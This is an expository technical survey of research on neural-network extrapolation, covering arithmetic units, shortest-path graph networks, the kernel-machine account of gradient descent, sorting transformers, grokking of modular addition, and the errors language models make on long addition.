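On an error scale where 0 is perfect and 100 matches an untrained network, the NALU scored 0.0 outside the training range on both addition and multiplication. The best ordinary network scored 42.6 on addition and 10.1 on multiplication. In principle, the unit could compute the factorial step (k + 1)p at any magnitude, but only with exact weights, and tanh and the sigmoid never quite reach 1. With weights of 0.999, a product of 10¹² comes out 2.7% too low. The formula also discards signs, so it gives 12 for −3 × 4. A version that received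 its inputs one after another had more than nine times the error of an untrained network on division outside the training range.

Later researchers found the NALU hard to train. One reason is that the slope of log(|x| + ε) has magnitude 1/(|x| + ε), which becomes very large when x is near zero and makes gradient descent unstable. In 2020, Andreas Madsen and Alexander Johansen replaced the NALU with separate units for addition and multiplication, which converged more consistently.

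Martius and Lampert's Equation Learner, described in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, has a wider choice of units: identity, sine, cosine, sigmoid and the product of two inputs. A penalty on the weights drives most of them to zero during training, leaving a short formula. Trained on pendulum angles and angular velocities between −2 and 2, the network learned the sine in the equation of motion and had an error of 0.016 on values out to ±4, compared with 0.364 for a tanh network.

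The network was less reliable with a longer formula, ((1 + x₂) sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄)/3. Nine runs out of ten converged to an approximation that fitted the training range and failed outside it. When Martius and Lampert removed the cosine units, which the formula doesn't need, every run found the correct formula. In another test, the true equations contained a division, which the network could not express. Its error just outside the training range was 0.062, worse than the tanh network's 0.018.

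So extra units can hurt as well as missing ones, just as extra layers did in the squaring networks of Xu and colleagues.

A less specific approach is to give the network more varied parts without choosing them for the task. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, added together sigmoid subnetworks of different depths. They argue that a model extrapolates better if its parts satisfy different kinds of differential equations, and a subnetwork's depth changes the order of its equation. This helped with a sine but made the results on tanh worse. On electricity data, it reduced the error from 15.0 to 11.5 for the shortest forecast window, but only from 12.2 to 12.0 for the longest. The improvement on the sine cannot last indefinitely either, because a weighted sum of sigmoid networks still levels off.

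### How much the designer supplied

In the networks of Xu and colleagues, the designer solved most of the shortest-path problem by supplying the loop over nodes, the rounds and the minimum. Training had to find only d + w. The result still helps explain when extrapolation works, but it is not evidence that a network can discover Bellman–Ford from examples.

Faber and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Neural Status Registers*, trained a network to take the minimum. Their unit subtracts one selected input from another and applies smooth tests for whether the difference is positive or zero. After training on whole numbers from −10 to 9, it correctly identified the larger of two numbers up to about 10¹³, while an ordinary network was at chance by 10⁵. Inside a graph network trained on 25 graphs of ten nodes, the unit learned to take the minimum, and errors stayed small on larger graphs and weights. But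 Faber and Wattenhofer supplied the message d + w and the number of rounds, and gave the network the correct distances after every round during training. Xu and colleagues had instead supplied the minimum and had their network learn the addition.

*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network with the minimum built in must compute the Bellman–Ford distances if it reaches the lowest possible loss on a few small, specially chosen training graphs. The network's feedforward modules can have several layers, so they could express many functions besides d + w. But the loss penalizes every non-zero weight, and no network can fit the training graphs with fewer non-zero weights than Bellman–Ford needs. If a network comes within a small ε of the lowest loss, its distances are off by at most a factor of 1 ± Mε on every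 graph, where M is the number of reachable nodes in the training set.

This guarantee is much stronger than a test score, but it covers only a fixed number of rounds, K. The graph can be any size, but the network does not find routes with more than K edges unless someone runs it again. The theorem also assumes the low loss rather than proving that gradient descent reaches it. Nerem and colleagues report that training with a similar penalty does reach it in practice.

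### Thirty algorithms and one architecture

The objection is weaker when one architecture has to learn many algorithms. CLRS-30, the standard benchmark for this, contains thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, including sorting, string matching and graph search. Networks usually train on inputs of up to 16 items and are tested on inputs of 64. During training, many also receive hints, which are the algorithm's correct intermediate states.

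*FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reached an average of 96.64%. It stores a list of numbers for every pair of items (i, k) and updates it from the pairs (i, j) and (j, k) for each possible middle item j. The Floyd–Warshall shortest-path algorithm follows the same pattern, but FloydNet learns how to combine the pairs instead of using a fixed minimum of sums.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) used a similar design without hints. One configuration, trained separately on each task, averaged 97.04%, and a single network trained on all thirty tasks averaged 97.20%. Choosing a different setting for some tasks raised the average to 97.98%, though Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results. Because one configuration was used for all thirty tasks, the designer did not supply the algorithm for each, though the pattern of pairs may suit many of them.

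These averages can make the networks look more dependable than they are. According to *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025), existing methods get most individual nodes right on Bellman–Ford but few whole graphs. If each of 64 nodes independently had a 97% chance of being right, only 14% of graphs would be entirely correct. *GraphBench* (2025), a newer benchmark with seven algorithmic tasks, criticises CLRS-30 for leaving out tasks with numerical answers. On shortest paths, for example, a network has to output the previous node on each route but not the distance. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) says that most research in the field checks only the outputs, not whether the network followed the algorithm.

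Mohsenvand tested the dependence on numbers by changing the input numbers in ways that should leave every answer the same. On Bellman–Ford, up to 636 of the general network's 2,048 answers changed. None changed in a second version, which uses numbers only in comparisons and adds up route lengths by a fixed rule.

The gap was wider on a map of 250 towns, where the furthest town was 63 roads from the source. No training graph had a route longer than 15 roads. Three copies of the general network predicted the previous town correctly for 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 towns, and every error was for a town at least 27 roads from the source. All three copies of the network with the fixed rule were right for every town. Mohsenvand calls such built-in arithmetic "a ceiling rather than a result" and reports separately on the tasks that use this rule.

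## Connected shapes: the claim that trained networks only compare inputs with their training data

The shortest-path networks extrapolated because their designers had built part of the algorithm into them. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos gives a general reason to expect little extrapolation from training alone. He derives a formula for a trained network's output as a sum over its training examples, and concludes that deep networks are approximately equivalent to kernel machines, an older method that memorises its training data and compares new inputs with them.

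A kernel machine predicts

g(x) = Σₙ aₙK(x, xₙ) + b,

where x is the new input, xₙ is the nth training input, K is a similarity function called the kernel, and aₙ and b are fixed numbers. A common kernel is a bell curve that falls towards zero as the distance between x and xₙ grows. With that kernel, the nearest training examples decide the prediction, and far away from all of them the prediction returns to b. A network that worked like this could interpolate well but could not extrapolate.

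In his slides *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, Domingos rejects the common claim that deep networks discover new representations, and calls them "just kernel machines with a particular kernel". He was a little milder in the University of Washington's interview *Uncovering secrets of the black box* (2020), describing deep networks as easier to understand than people had thought, but also less revolutionary.

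### Deriving the formula

Let f(x, w) be the network's output for input x when its weights are w = (w₁, …, w_d). There are N training examples (xₙ, yₙ), and the loss is the average of ½(f(xₙ, w) − yₙ)². Write eₙ(t) for the error f(xₙ, w(t)) − yₙ at training time t. If gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, each weight changes at the rate

dwⱼ/dt = −(1/N) Σₙ eₙ(t) · ∂f(xₙ)/∂wⱼ.

When the weights change, the output for any other input x changes too. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the sum over j of ∂f(x)/∂wⱼ · dwⱼ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

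df(x)/dt = −(1/N) Σₙ eₙ(t) Kₜ(x, xₙ), with Kₜ(x, xₙ) = Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂wⱼ · ∂f(xₙ)/∂wⱼ.

The kernel Kₜ is large when a small change in the weights that raises the output at xₙ also raises it at x. Adding up the changes from the start of training to its end at time T gives the formula:

f(x, w(T)) = f(x, w(0)) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫₀ᵀ eₙ(t) Kₜ(x, xₙ) dt.

For another loss function, eₙ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output.

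The model f(x) = wx has only one weight, so every term is easy to calculate. Suppose the training examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), and w starts at 0. The derivative of wx with respect to w is x, so the kernel is x·xₙ throughout training. Gradient descent moves w towards 3 along the curve w(t) = 3 − 3e^(−2.5t). The errors on the two examples are −3e^(−2.5t) and −6e^(−2.5t), which add up to −1.2 and −2.4 over the whole of training. The formula then gives

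f(x) = 0 + ½(1.2 · x + 2.4 · 2x) = 3x.

At x = 1,000, the example (1, 3) contributes 600 and the example (2, 6) contributes 2,400. They add up to the correct output, 3,000, even though the input is 500 times the largest training input. This kernel does not measure closeness, since K(1000, 2) is 2,000 while K(2, 2) is 4.

### The step to a kernel machine

The formula is not yet a kernel machine, because the errors and the kernel both change during training. Domingos multiplies and divides each term by the integral of Kₜ over all of training, which he calls the path kernel. Each coefficient aₙ is then an average of the errors on one example, weighted by Kₜ(x, xₙ). It therefore depends on the new input x, as he acknowledges in a remark. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) discusses this dependence as a limitation of the theorem.

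Letting the coefficients vary with x is a serious limitation, because any function g can then be written in this form. For any training input x₁ and any kernel K that is never zero, setting a₁(x) = (g(x) − b)/K(x, x₁) and the other coefficients to zero reproduces g exactly.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, prefer to stop one step earlier, at the formula with the integral. They write that this formula establishes that the network's rate of change is a kernel machine at each moment. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) proves an exact version for training in finite steps, in which the network is a sum of kernel machines, one for each step.

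### Filling a shape from its outline

Courtois and colleagues also tested whether training finds a simple algorithm when the network has the capacity to implement it. They adapted their problem from a debate about whether early networks could recognise connected shapes, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert discussed in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. In the new version, the network receives the outline of a connected shape and has to fill it in, instead of deciding whether a shape is connected.

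The simple algorithm scans each row of the image from the left and counts the outline pixels. A pixel lies inside the shape if the count so far is odd.

Courtois and colleagues generated 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images of irregular shapes. They trained a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again, so that distant parts of the image can affect each other. On the test images, the predicted and true shapes overlapped on 99.80% of the area they covered together. The network also filled several tricky new shapes perfectly, but on a still more complicated shape the overlap was only 51%. They argue that a network with the right algorithm would have filled this shape too.

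This is weak evidence because it consists of a single failure, with no average over a set of harder shapes. The counting rule also doesn't fully solve the task. Where an outline runs along a row, as at the top of a square, the count rises at every pixel, so the rule marks only every other pixel as inside. A correct rule would have to check whether the outline crosses the row or only touches it. The failure shows that the U-Net had not learned a fully general method of filling shapes, but not that training missed a simple solution available to the network.

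### A single row of pixels

The one-dimensional version is a better test, because the counting rule defines the correct answer. The input is a row of 128 bits, and each output bit is 1 if the number of ones up to and including that position is odd. For the short row 010010, the answer is 011100. This is the parity task again, with an answer required at every position.

Courtois and colleagues designed a network that can do this exactly. For two bits u and v, the parity of their sum equals max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u), which two ReLU units can compute. Applying this to neighbouring pairs halves the row, so 1101 becomes 01 and then 1. A row of 128 bits needs seven rounds. To get the answer for position k, the network applies the same procedure to the first k bits, padded with zeros.

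They then trained networks with this structure from examples. The training set had 10,000 rows, out of roughly 10¹⁴ possible rows with ten ones. The results depended heavily on details of the design:

- With layers at least eight units wide, training found an exact solution without help. A network trained on rows with ten ones had an error of about 10⁻⁷ on 100,000 rows with twenty.
- With narrower layers, training never found the solution unless the weights started very close to the correct ones, although two units are enough to represent it.
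- After a slight change, such as a wider window in one layer, training no longer converged at any width.
- With extra layers inserted, a network trained on ten ones reached a low error but not an exact solution. Its error was about 10⁻⁴ on rows with four ones, 10⁻³ on rows with ten and 10⁻² on rows with twenty.

The test rows with twenty ones are outside the training range in the number of ones, but not in length. Courtois and colleagues accept that the wide network had learned the correct algorithm, but they take the fragility of the result as support for Domingos and conclude that "a network only learns based on similarity". The abstract of the published version of *Can neural networks extrapolate?* is worded more strongly, with the phrase "no extrapolation capability" for tasks that become complex.

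The fragility is real, but the enlarged network's errors do not fit the similarity account well. If resemblance to the training rows determined the error, it should have been lowest on rows with ten ones. Instead, it was ten times lower on rows with four ones, which also lie outside the training range, than on rows with ten. The error seems to increase with the difficulty of the row, as it would if the network carried out roughly the right procedure with small mistakes.

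In another experiment, Courtois and colleagues stayed close to the conditions of Domingos's theorem by using plain gradient descent on all the examples at once. Each row had 64 bits and exactly two ones, and the network had to say whether the centre of the row lay between them. After training on 1,024 examples, it was right on all 2,016 possible rows. This was interpolation, since every row had the same length and the same number of ones. But looking up the nearest training row would not have solved the task, because rows at the same distance from a given row can have different answers. With more than two ones, plain gradient descent no longer gave accurate answers outside the training set. Switching to Adam, a more elaborate training method, fixed the problem, but they could not derive the formula for Adam.

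### Extending the formula to ordinary training

Most training uses a small random batch of examples at each step. Many methods also add momentum, which carries over a fading share of earlier steps. Some, including Adam, scale the step separately for each weight. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* extends the formula to all of these methods, with the formula now describing the average output over the random choice of batches. With step size η, the leftover error is of order η for plain stochastic gradient descent and for momentum, and of order √η for Adam. Momentum makes the influence of past errors fade exponentially, and Adam changes how much each weight counts in the kernel. The proofs require smooth networks, so they do not fully cover ReLU networks, whose units can switch on or off during training.

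*Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) derives the next correction, which depends on the curvature of the loss and the noise from random batches. The corrected formula still contains the sum over training examples, so *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization* (Morel, 2026) describes a network's prediction as a "trajectory-dependent interpolation of the training data".

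The formula can explain some failures outside the training range. One experiment in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* fits the line 2x + 1 on inputs from 0 to 1.98, using six ReLU units. When all six kinks start at 1, training adjusts every unit and the test error falls steadily. When one kink starts at 2, that unit outputs zero on every training input, so training never changes it. For inputs above 2, the unit adds an output determined by its initial weights, and the test error stays higher. In the formula, this contribution is part of the initial output f(x, w(0)), and no training example corrects it.

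The experiments with images are less convincing. The researchers trained a network on handwritten digits, tested it on printed ones and called its performance poor. According to Morel's slides, it classified 77 of 100 printed digits correctly, while guessing would get about 10 right. In other tests, the networks failed to group digits or letters that were missing from their training data. The networks had never received labels for these characters, so the failure is weak evidence of whether they had learned a function.

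### Why the formula does not settle the question

The formula holds for any model whose output varies smoothly with its weights, including models that extrapolate perfectly. A second model with one weight, f(x) = w · min(x, 2), is identical to wx at the training inputs 1 and 2, so its weight follows the same path to 3, with the same errors at every moment. At x = 1,000 it predicts 6, whereas wx predicts 3,000. Both predictions are weighted sums over the same two examples. They differ because the kernel is min(x, 2) · min(xₙ, 2) for the second model and x · xₙ for wx, and each kernel comes from the model's design.

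In Morel's sense, the correct prediction of 3,000 is an interpolation because it is a weighted sum over training examples. This sense is much broader than prediction within the training range, and it also differs from the convex-hull definition. "Memorise" is misleading in a similar way. After training, the model wx contains only the number 3, from which nobody could recover the two examples, and it makes each prediction with one multiplication. The formula correctly explains how the weight came to be 3, but the model does not compare the input with the training examples when it predicts.

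In larger networks, training also changes the kernel. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* shows this with a network that separates points on a circle from points inside it. The 100 nearest neighbours of a point near the boundary come from both classes when measured by ordinary distance. Most of a point's 100 nearest neighbours share its label when measured by the kernel at the end of training. Training therefore determines which examples count as similar, so saying that the network compares a new input with similar examples explains little. The kernel accumulates along a path that depends on the learning algorithm, the training set and the training time, as *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) notes for a closely related kernel.

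The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a related objection in Communications of the ACM. He argues that neural networks, unlike kernel machines, learn their features from the data, so an explanation of their success has to go beyond kernels. Under suitable conditions, infinitely wide networks are an exception, because their kernel stays fixed during training. But the theorem of Xu and colleagues on extrapolating linear targets is about these networks, so even a true kernel machine can extrapolate correctly if its kernel suits the task.

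The parity networks of Courtois and colleagues support the same conclusion. One learned an exact rule and another only an approximate one, and a formula that covers both can't be used to distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires testing the networks outside the training range or examining the steps inside them, as researchers have done with networks trained to sort.

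## Sorting: one training set, two learned algorithms

Networks with the same design, training data and perfect test accuracy can learn different algorithms. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. All the networks they compared sorted lists of the training length without errors, but only some could sort much longer lists.

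### Removing the second attention layer

Each input is a list of K different whole numbers between 1 and N in random order, followed by a separator. The transformer then writes the numbers from smallest to largest, one at a time. After writing 7, for example, it has to find the smallest number in the input above 7. In most experiments K was 16 during training, and the test lists contained between 2 and N numbers. Every number has its own token, and the longer test lists go beyond the training range only in length, not in the size of their numbers.

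The networks had two layers, each with one attention head (a separate attention calculation), though a single attention layer is enough for this task in principle. They had no positional encoding. Gatmiry and colleagues say that including one would have prevented the networks from handling longer lists. Training ran for 60,000 steps, each on 4,096 new lists, and continued long after the networks reached 100% accuracy.

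Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each trained network and tested it again. In almost every network, the share of lists sorted correctly either stayed at 100% or fell to about zero. Removing the first attention layer always reduced it to zero. The researchers call a network single-stage if it works without the second attention layer and two-stage if it doesn't. Two-stage networks stayed almost perfectly accurate on longer lists, while single-stage networks failed.

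### Longer lists have smaller gaps

Numbers in a longer list are closer together, because they still come from the range 1 to N. The mean gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and the chance that a given gap equals 1 is K/N. For N = 512:

| Numbers in the list | Mean gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30.2 | 3% |
| 64 | 7.9 | 12.5% |
| 256 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 512 | 1.0 | 100% |

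A single-stage network usually attends most to the correct next number, but it also attends to some larger ones. Gatmiry and colleagues counted the numbers that received more than 4% of the attention and found an average of about 3.6 at the training length and 8.7 in lists eight times as long. They suggest that the feedforward layers then pick the right number out of this mixture, which would get harder when there are more candidates and they are closer together.

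A shuffled list of consecutive integers, such as 101 to 116, has the same crowding at the training length. Single-stage networks cannot sort such lists, but two-stage networks can. The difficulty seems to come from several candidates in a row that are only one apart. An isolated pair like 101 and 102 is probably not enough to cause it, because with N = 256 the average training list contains about one such pair, and single-stage networks still sort those lists correctly.

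Testing on random lists would not reveal this weakness. With N = 256, a random list of 16 numbers is a run of consecutive integers about twice in 10²³ draws, and training used only about 250 million lists. A perfect score on random lists of the training length therefore does not show which algorithm the network learned.

Longer training lists made single-stage networks better at sorting consecutive integers. Networks trained on lists of 32 numbers got 89% of the numbers in a fully consecutive list right, and those trained on lists of 64 got them all right. But longer training lists contain fewer large gaps, and networks trained on them failed at gaps that other networks could handle. Every network failed abruptly once a single gap exceeded a certain size, so none had learned to sort every possible list. That size was usually larger for two-stage networks.

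### How the two layers share the work

In two-stage networks, the first attention layer mostly handles small gaps and the second mostly handles large ones. When the next number is only one higher, most of these networks can find it without the second attention layer, but at larger gaps they need that layer. Gatmiry and colleagues also forced each layer in turn to attend to a wrong number and recorded how often the network then wrote that number. At a gap of 20, redirecting the first layer's direct route to the output almost never changed the answer, while redirecting the second layer almost always did.

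At intermediate gaps, the first layer also seems to narrow the second layer's search. Suppose the network has just written 250 and the next numbers are 262 and 275. The first layer may attend to both, and its output suggests that the answer is not much above 275. The second layer only has to compare numbers between 250 and that limit, instead of ranking the whole list.

To test this, Gatmiry and colleagues fixed the current number at 250 and forced the first layer to attend to higher and higher numbers. The number that received most of the second layer's attention also rose, usually staying between 250 and the forced target, and levelled off near 300. For gaps of average size, the second layer attended to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first layer.

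This hint cannot fully explain success on the longest lists. The pattern did not hold when the forced target was very close to the current number, and in a long list the next number usually is very close. The first layer's ability to handle small gaps probably matters more in long lists. In lists eight times the training length, the first layer attended to about 3.1 candidates in two-stage networks, compared with 8.7 in single-stage ones.

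### Finding the minimum

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same architecture to find the smallest number in a list, using training lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Some networks again needed the second attention layer and others did not, but this time the single-stage networks were more accurate on longer lists.

The two-stage networks made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum. The second-smallest number is on average about 240 above the smallest in a list of 16, but only about 16 above it in a list of 256. The single-stage networks were weaker on repeated numbers. If the minimum has attention score s₁ and each of n copies of the next number has score s₂, the minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if s₁ − s₂ > ln n. But even in a list of 256, a given number has only about a 6% chance of appearing again.

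In a third task, the network had to make change by always taking the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 17, it has to write the remainders 5 and 0. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins, but the relationship was weaker.

Researchers often assume that training favours simple solutions and that simple solutions generalise better. If simplicity means using fewer attention layers, finding the minimum fits this idea and sorting contradicts it. In both tasks, generalisation seems to depend more on whether the inputs a solution handles badly become common in longer lists.

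The number of layers is also a crude measure of simplicity. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, single-stage networks sorted longer lists correctly, and so did networks with one layer. Single-stage sorting therefore fails only in networks with one head per layer, and adding a second layer is not the only way to avoid this.

### Modular addition and delayed generalisation

Modular addition is a well-studied example of recovering a learned procedure from a network's weights. The sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small tasks of this type. Some networks fitted their training examples while still performing at chance on unseen examples, and became accurate on the unseen ones only much later. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

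In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The transformer soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but took about 10,000 passes through the data to become accurate on the rest.

They found that the network turns addition into rotation. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. It represents b in the same way, and combines the two with the identity

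cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. It then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 is 14 × 8 = 112 steps out of 113 away, almost a full turn, so it scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score about 1.4.

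Nanda and colleagues checked their explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

They also tracked these frequencies during training. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. The trigonometric procedure then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, with almost no change in test loss. Over the next few thousand passes, the network lost its memorised answers and test accuracy rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and so favours the procedure that needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, their networks did not grok this task.

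The size of the initial weights also matters. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) linked grokking to the size of a network's weights, and used this link to induce grokking on images, language and molecules and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), controlling the size of the initial weights is enough to do both.

None of this is extrapolation to larger numbers. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and the test pairs come from the same table as the training pairs. The network filled in the missing 70% of that table, but it has no token for a number above 112.

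Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, make a similar criticism of grokking experiments and propose a test with growing inputs. A transformer trains on inputs up to some size and may then retrain on a few more examples as the size grows, but the number of extra examples can increase only with the logarithm of the size. Going from 100 to 1,000 items therefore allows no more new examples than going from 10 to 100. In their experiments, transformers passed the test on sorting but not on finding the shortest path between two given nodes. The two-stage sorting networks met a stricter requirement because they gave correct answers without retraining.

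### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks can learn modular addition in more than one way. They call the procedure found by Nanda and colleagues the clock. It has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, which an attention layer can do. In the pizza procedure, the network averages the points for a and b on the circle. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. The network can identify this line using absolute values, which ReLU units can compute.

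For addition modulo 59, with w = 2πk/59, the pizza procedure gives an answer c a score of approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The clock's score lacks the first factor. This factor is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Trained networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different frequencies. One pizza network was right on 32.8% of pairs with one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with six.

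Zhong and colleagues classified networks partly by whether the score of the correct answer depended on a − b. They varied how much the attention could respond to the input. Networks mostly learned the pizza procedure when the attention could respond only a little, and the clock when it could respond more. Wider networks needed more responsive attention to learn the clock. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles.

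In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two algorithms. They re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that, in the clock network, the inputs to the first feedforward layer formed the same flat disc of midpoints as in the pizza network. They conclude that the clock, as originally described, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

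*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes a common strategy that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem implies that any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for instance, the number must be 10. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows down the possible answers, and only the correct answer fits every frequency well. The number of frequencies such a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

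Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends partly on how detailed the description is. In modular addition, all networks that answer every pair correctly give the same answers, so only their internal workings can distinguish them. The two kinds of sorting network are easier to tell apart because they give different answers on longer lists.

### What decides which solution emerges

Small changes in the scale of the starting weights determined whether networks became two-stage. With N = 128 and random weights of scale 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. When the second layer's scale was increased to 0.013, all 100 did, and when the first layer's was increased to 0.012 instead, none did. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger initial weights develops first. If that is the first layer, it may solve the task before the second becomes useful.

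The difficulty of the task relative to the network's size also affects which algorithm it learns. Nearly all networks were single-stage when there were 64 possible numbers, but most were two-stage when there were 512. Representing each number by a longer list of values made two-stage networks less common. With 256 possible numbers, all networks were two-stage when the lists had 32 values, and none were when the lists had 80.

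*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split among transformers trained from hundreds of random starts to count and to add. At many network sizes, the networks fell into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group on inputs longer than those in training, so a single training run can be misleading about what networks of a given size learn. Larger networks were more likely to be in the high-accuracy group.

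In modular addition, the starting weights affect which frequency each hidden unit learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that each unit begins with a random mixture of frequencies, which compete during training. The frequency that comes to dominate has the best combination of initial strength and alignment between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

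The training method can change how a network implements the same algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) found the trigonometric procedure in every modular-addition network that grokked. With ordinary gradients and Adam, the procedure effectively used about 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer. When they gave every unit a learning signal of equal size, it used 254, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Networks that used more units tolerated the loss of units better. Networks that used fewer units were about twice as fast at learning modular subtraction afterwards, largely because they could use the idle units.

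In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the training data instead. They trained transformers to decide whether brackets are properly nested, as in `(())`, but the training examples also fitted a simpler rule, that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The two rules disagree on a string such as `)(`. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected the range of weight settings that implement each rule with low loss. By making some examples count more in training, they changed the share of networks that learned each rule. The method requires knowing both rules in advance, which is realistic for brackets but much harder for most other tasks.

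## Adding long numbers

People add long numbers by applying the same rule to each column, from right to left. They add the two digits and any carry, write down the last digit of the sum, and carry a 1 if the sum is 10 or more. Because the rule never changes, someone who learned it on short numbers can add long ones. Many language models cannot do this reliably, and researchers have partly worked out why.

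A language model normally writes its answer from the left, but the first digit can depend on the last column. For example, 4,572 + 3,429 = 8,001, while 4,572 + 3,427 = 7,999. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual digit order as a poor fit for models that write from left to right. To get the first digit immediately, a network needs a rule that doesn't involve working out each carry in turn from the right. It can skip any columns immediately to the right whose digits add up to 9, and carry a 1 if the next column adds up to 10 or more. In both sums above, the hundreds and tens columns add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units column.

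### Sums of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues gave language models 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, all released in 2024 or 2025. The prompt asked for just the answer, and any response that contained the right number counted as correct.

Every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum. It still failed occasionally, when it didn't run code or copied the result incorrectly.

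The answer-only prompt discourages the models from writing out their working, but Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts and none did significantly better. Some of these models can also reason privately before they answer, so the scores do not measure what a single forward pass can do.

Most wrong answers fitted one of two patterns. In a misaligned sum, the model shifts the digits of one number relative to the other. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number by one place gives 5,679,006. In a failed carry, the digits in a column and any incoming carry add up to 9 or 10, and the model carries a 1 when the total is 9 or doesn't carry when it is 10. Together, these patterns account for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were failed carries, while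 the other two models mostly misaligned the numbers.

Misalignment is partly related to how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits them into groups of three digits from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. It was clearly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. GPT-4o and, apparently, Claude Opus 4.1 use similar tokens, and their misaligned answers were most often off by three places. Those of the Gemini and Gemma models, which seem to use one token per digit, were usually off by one place. Three-digit tokens may not be harmful, since the models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall.

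Failed carries look more like random slips. Suppose a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets a sum with n borderline carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In a random sum, about 19% of columns are borderline, which gives these success rates:

| Digits | Borderline carries | Success if p = 1% | Success if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.8 | 96% | 82% |
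| 100 | 19 | 83% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 190 | 15% | below 0.01% |

Bie and colleagues tested this model on sums with exactly 15 borderline carries. They chose p to match each language model's success rate, then counted how many carries it got right before its first failure. The counts were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma, though several language models were less likely to fail at the last borderline carry.

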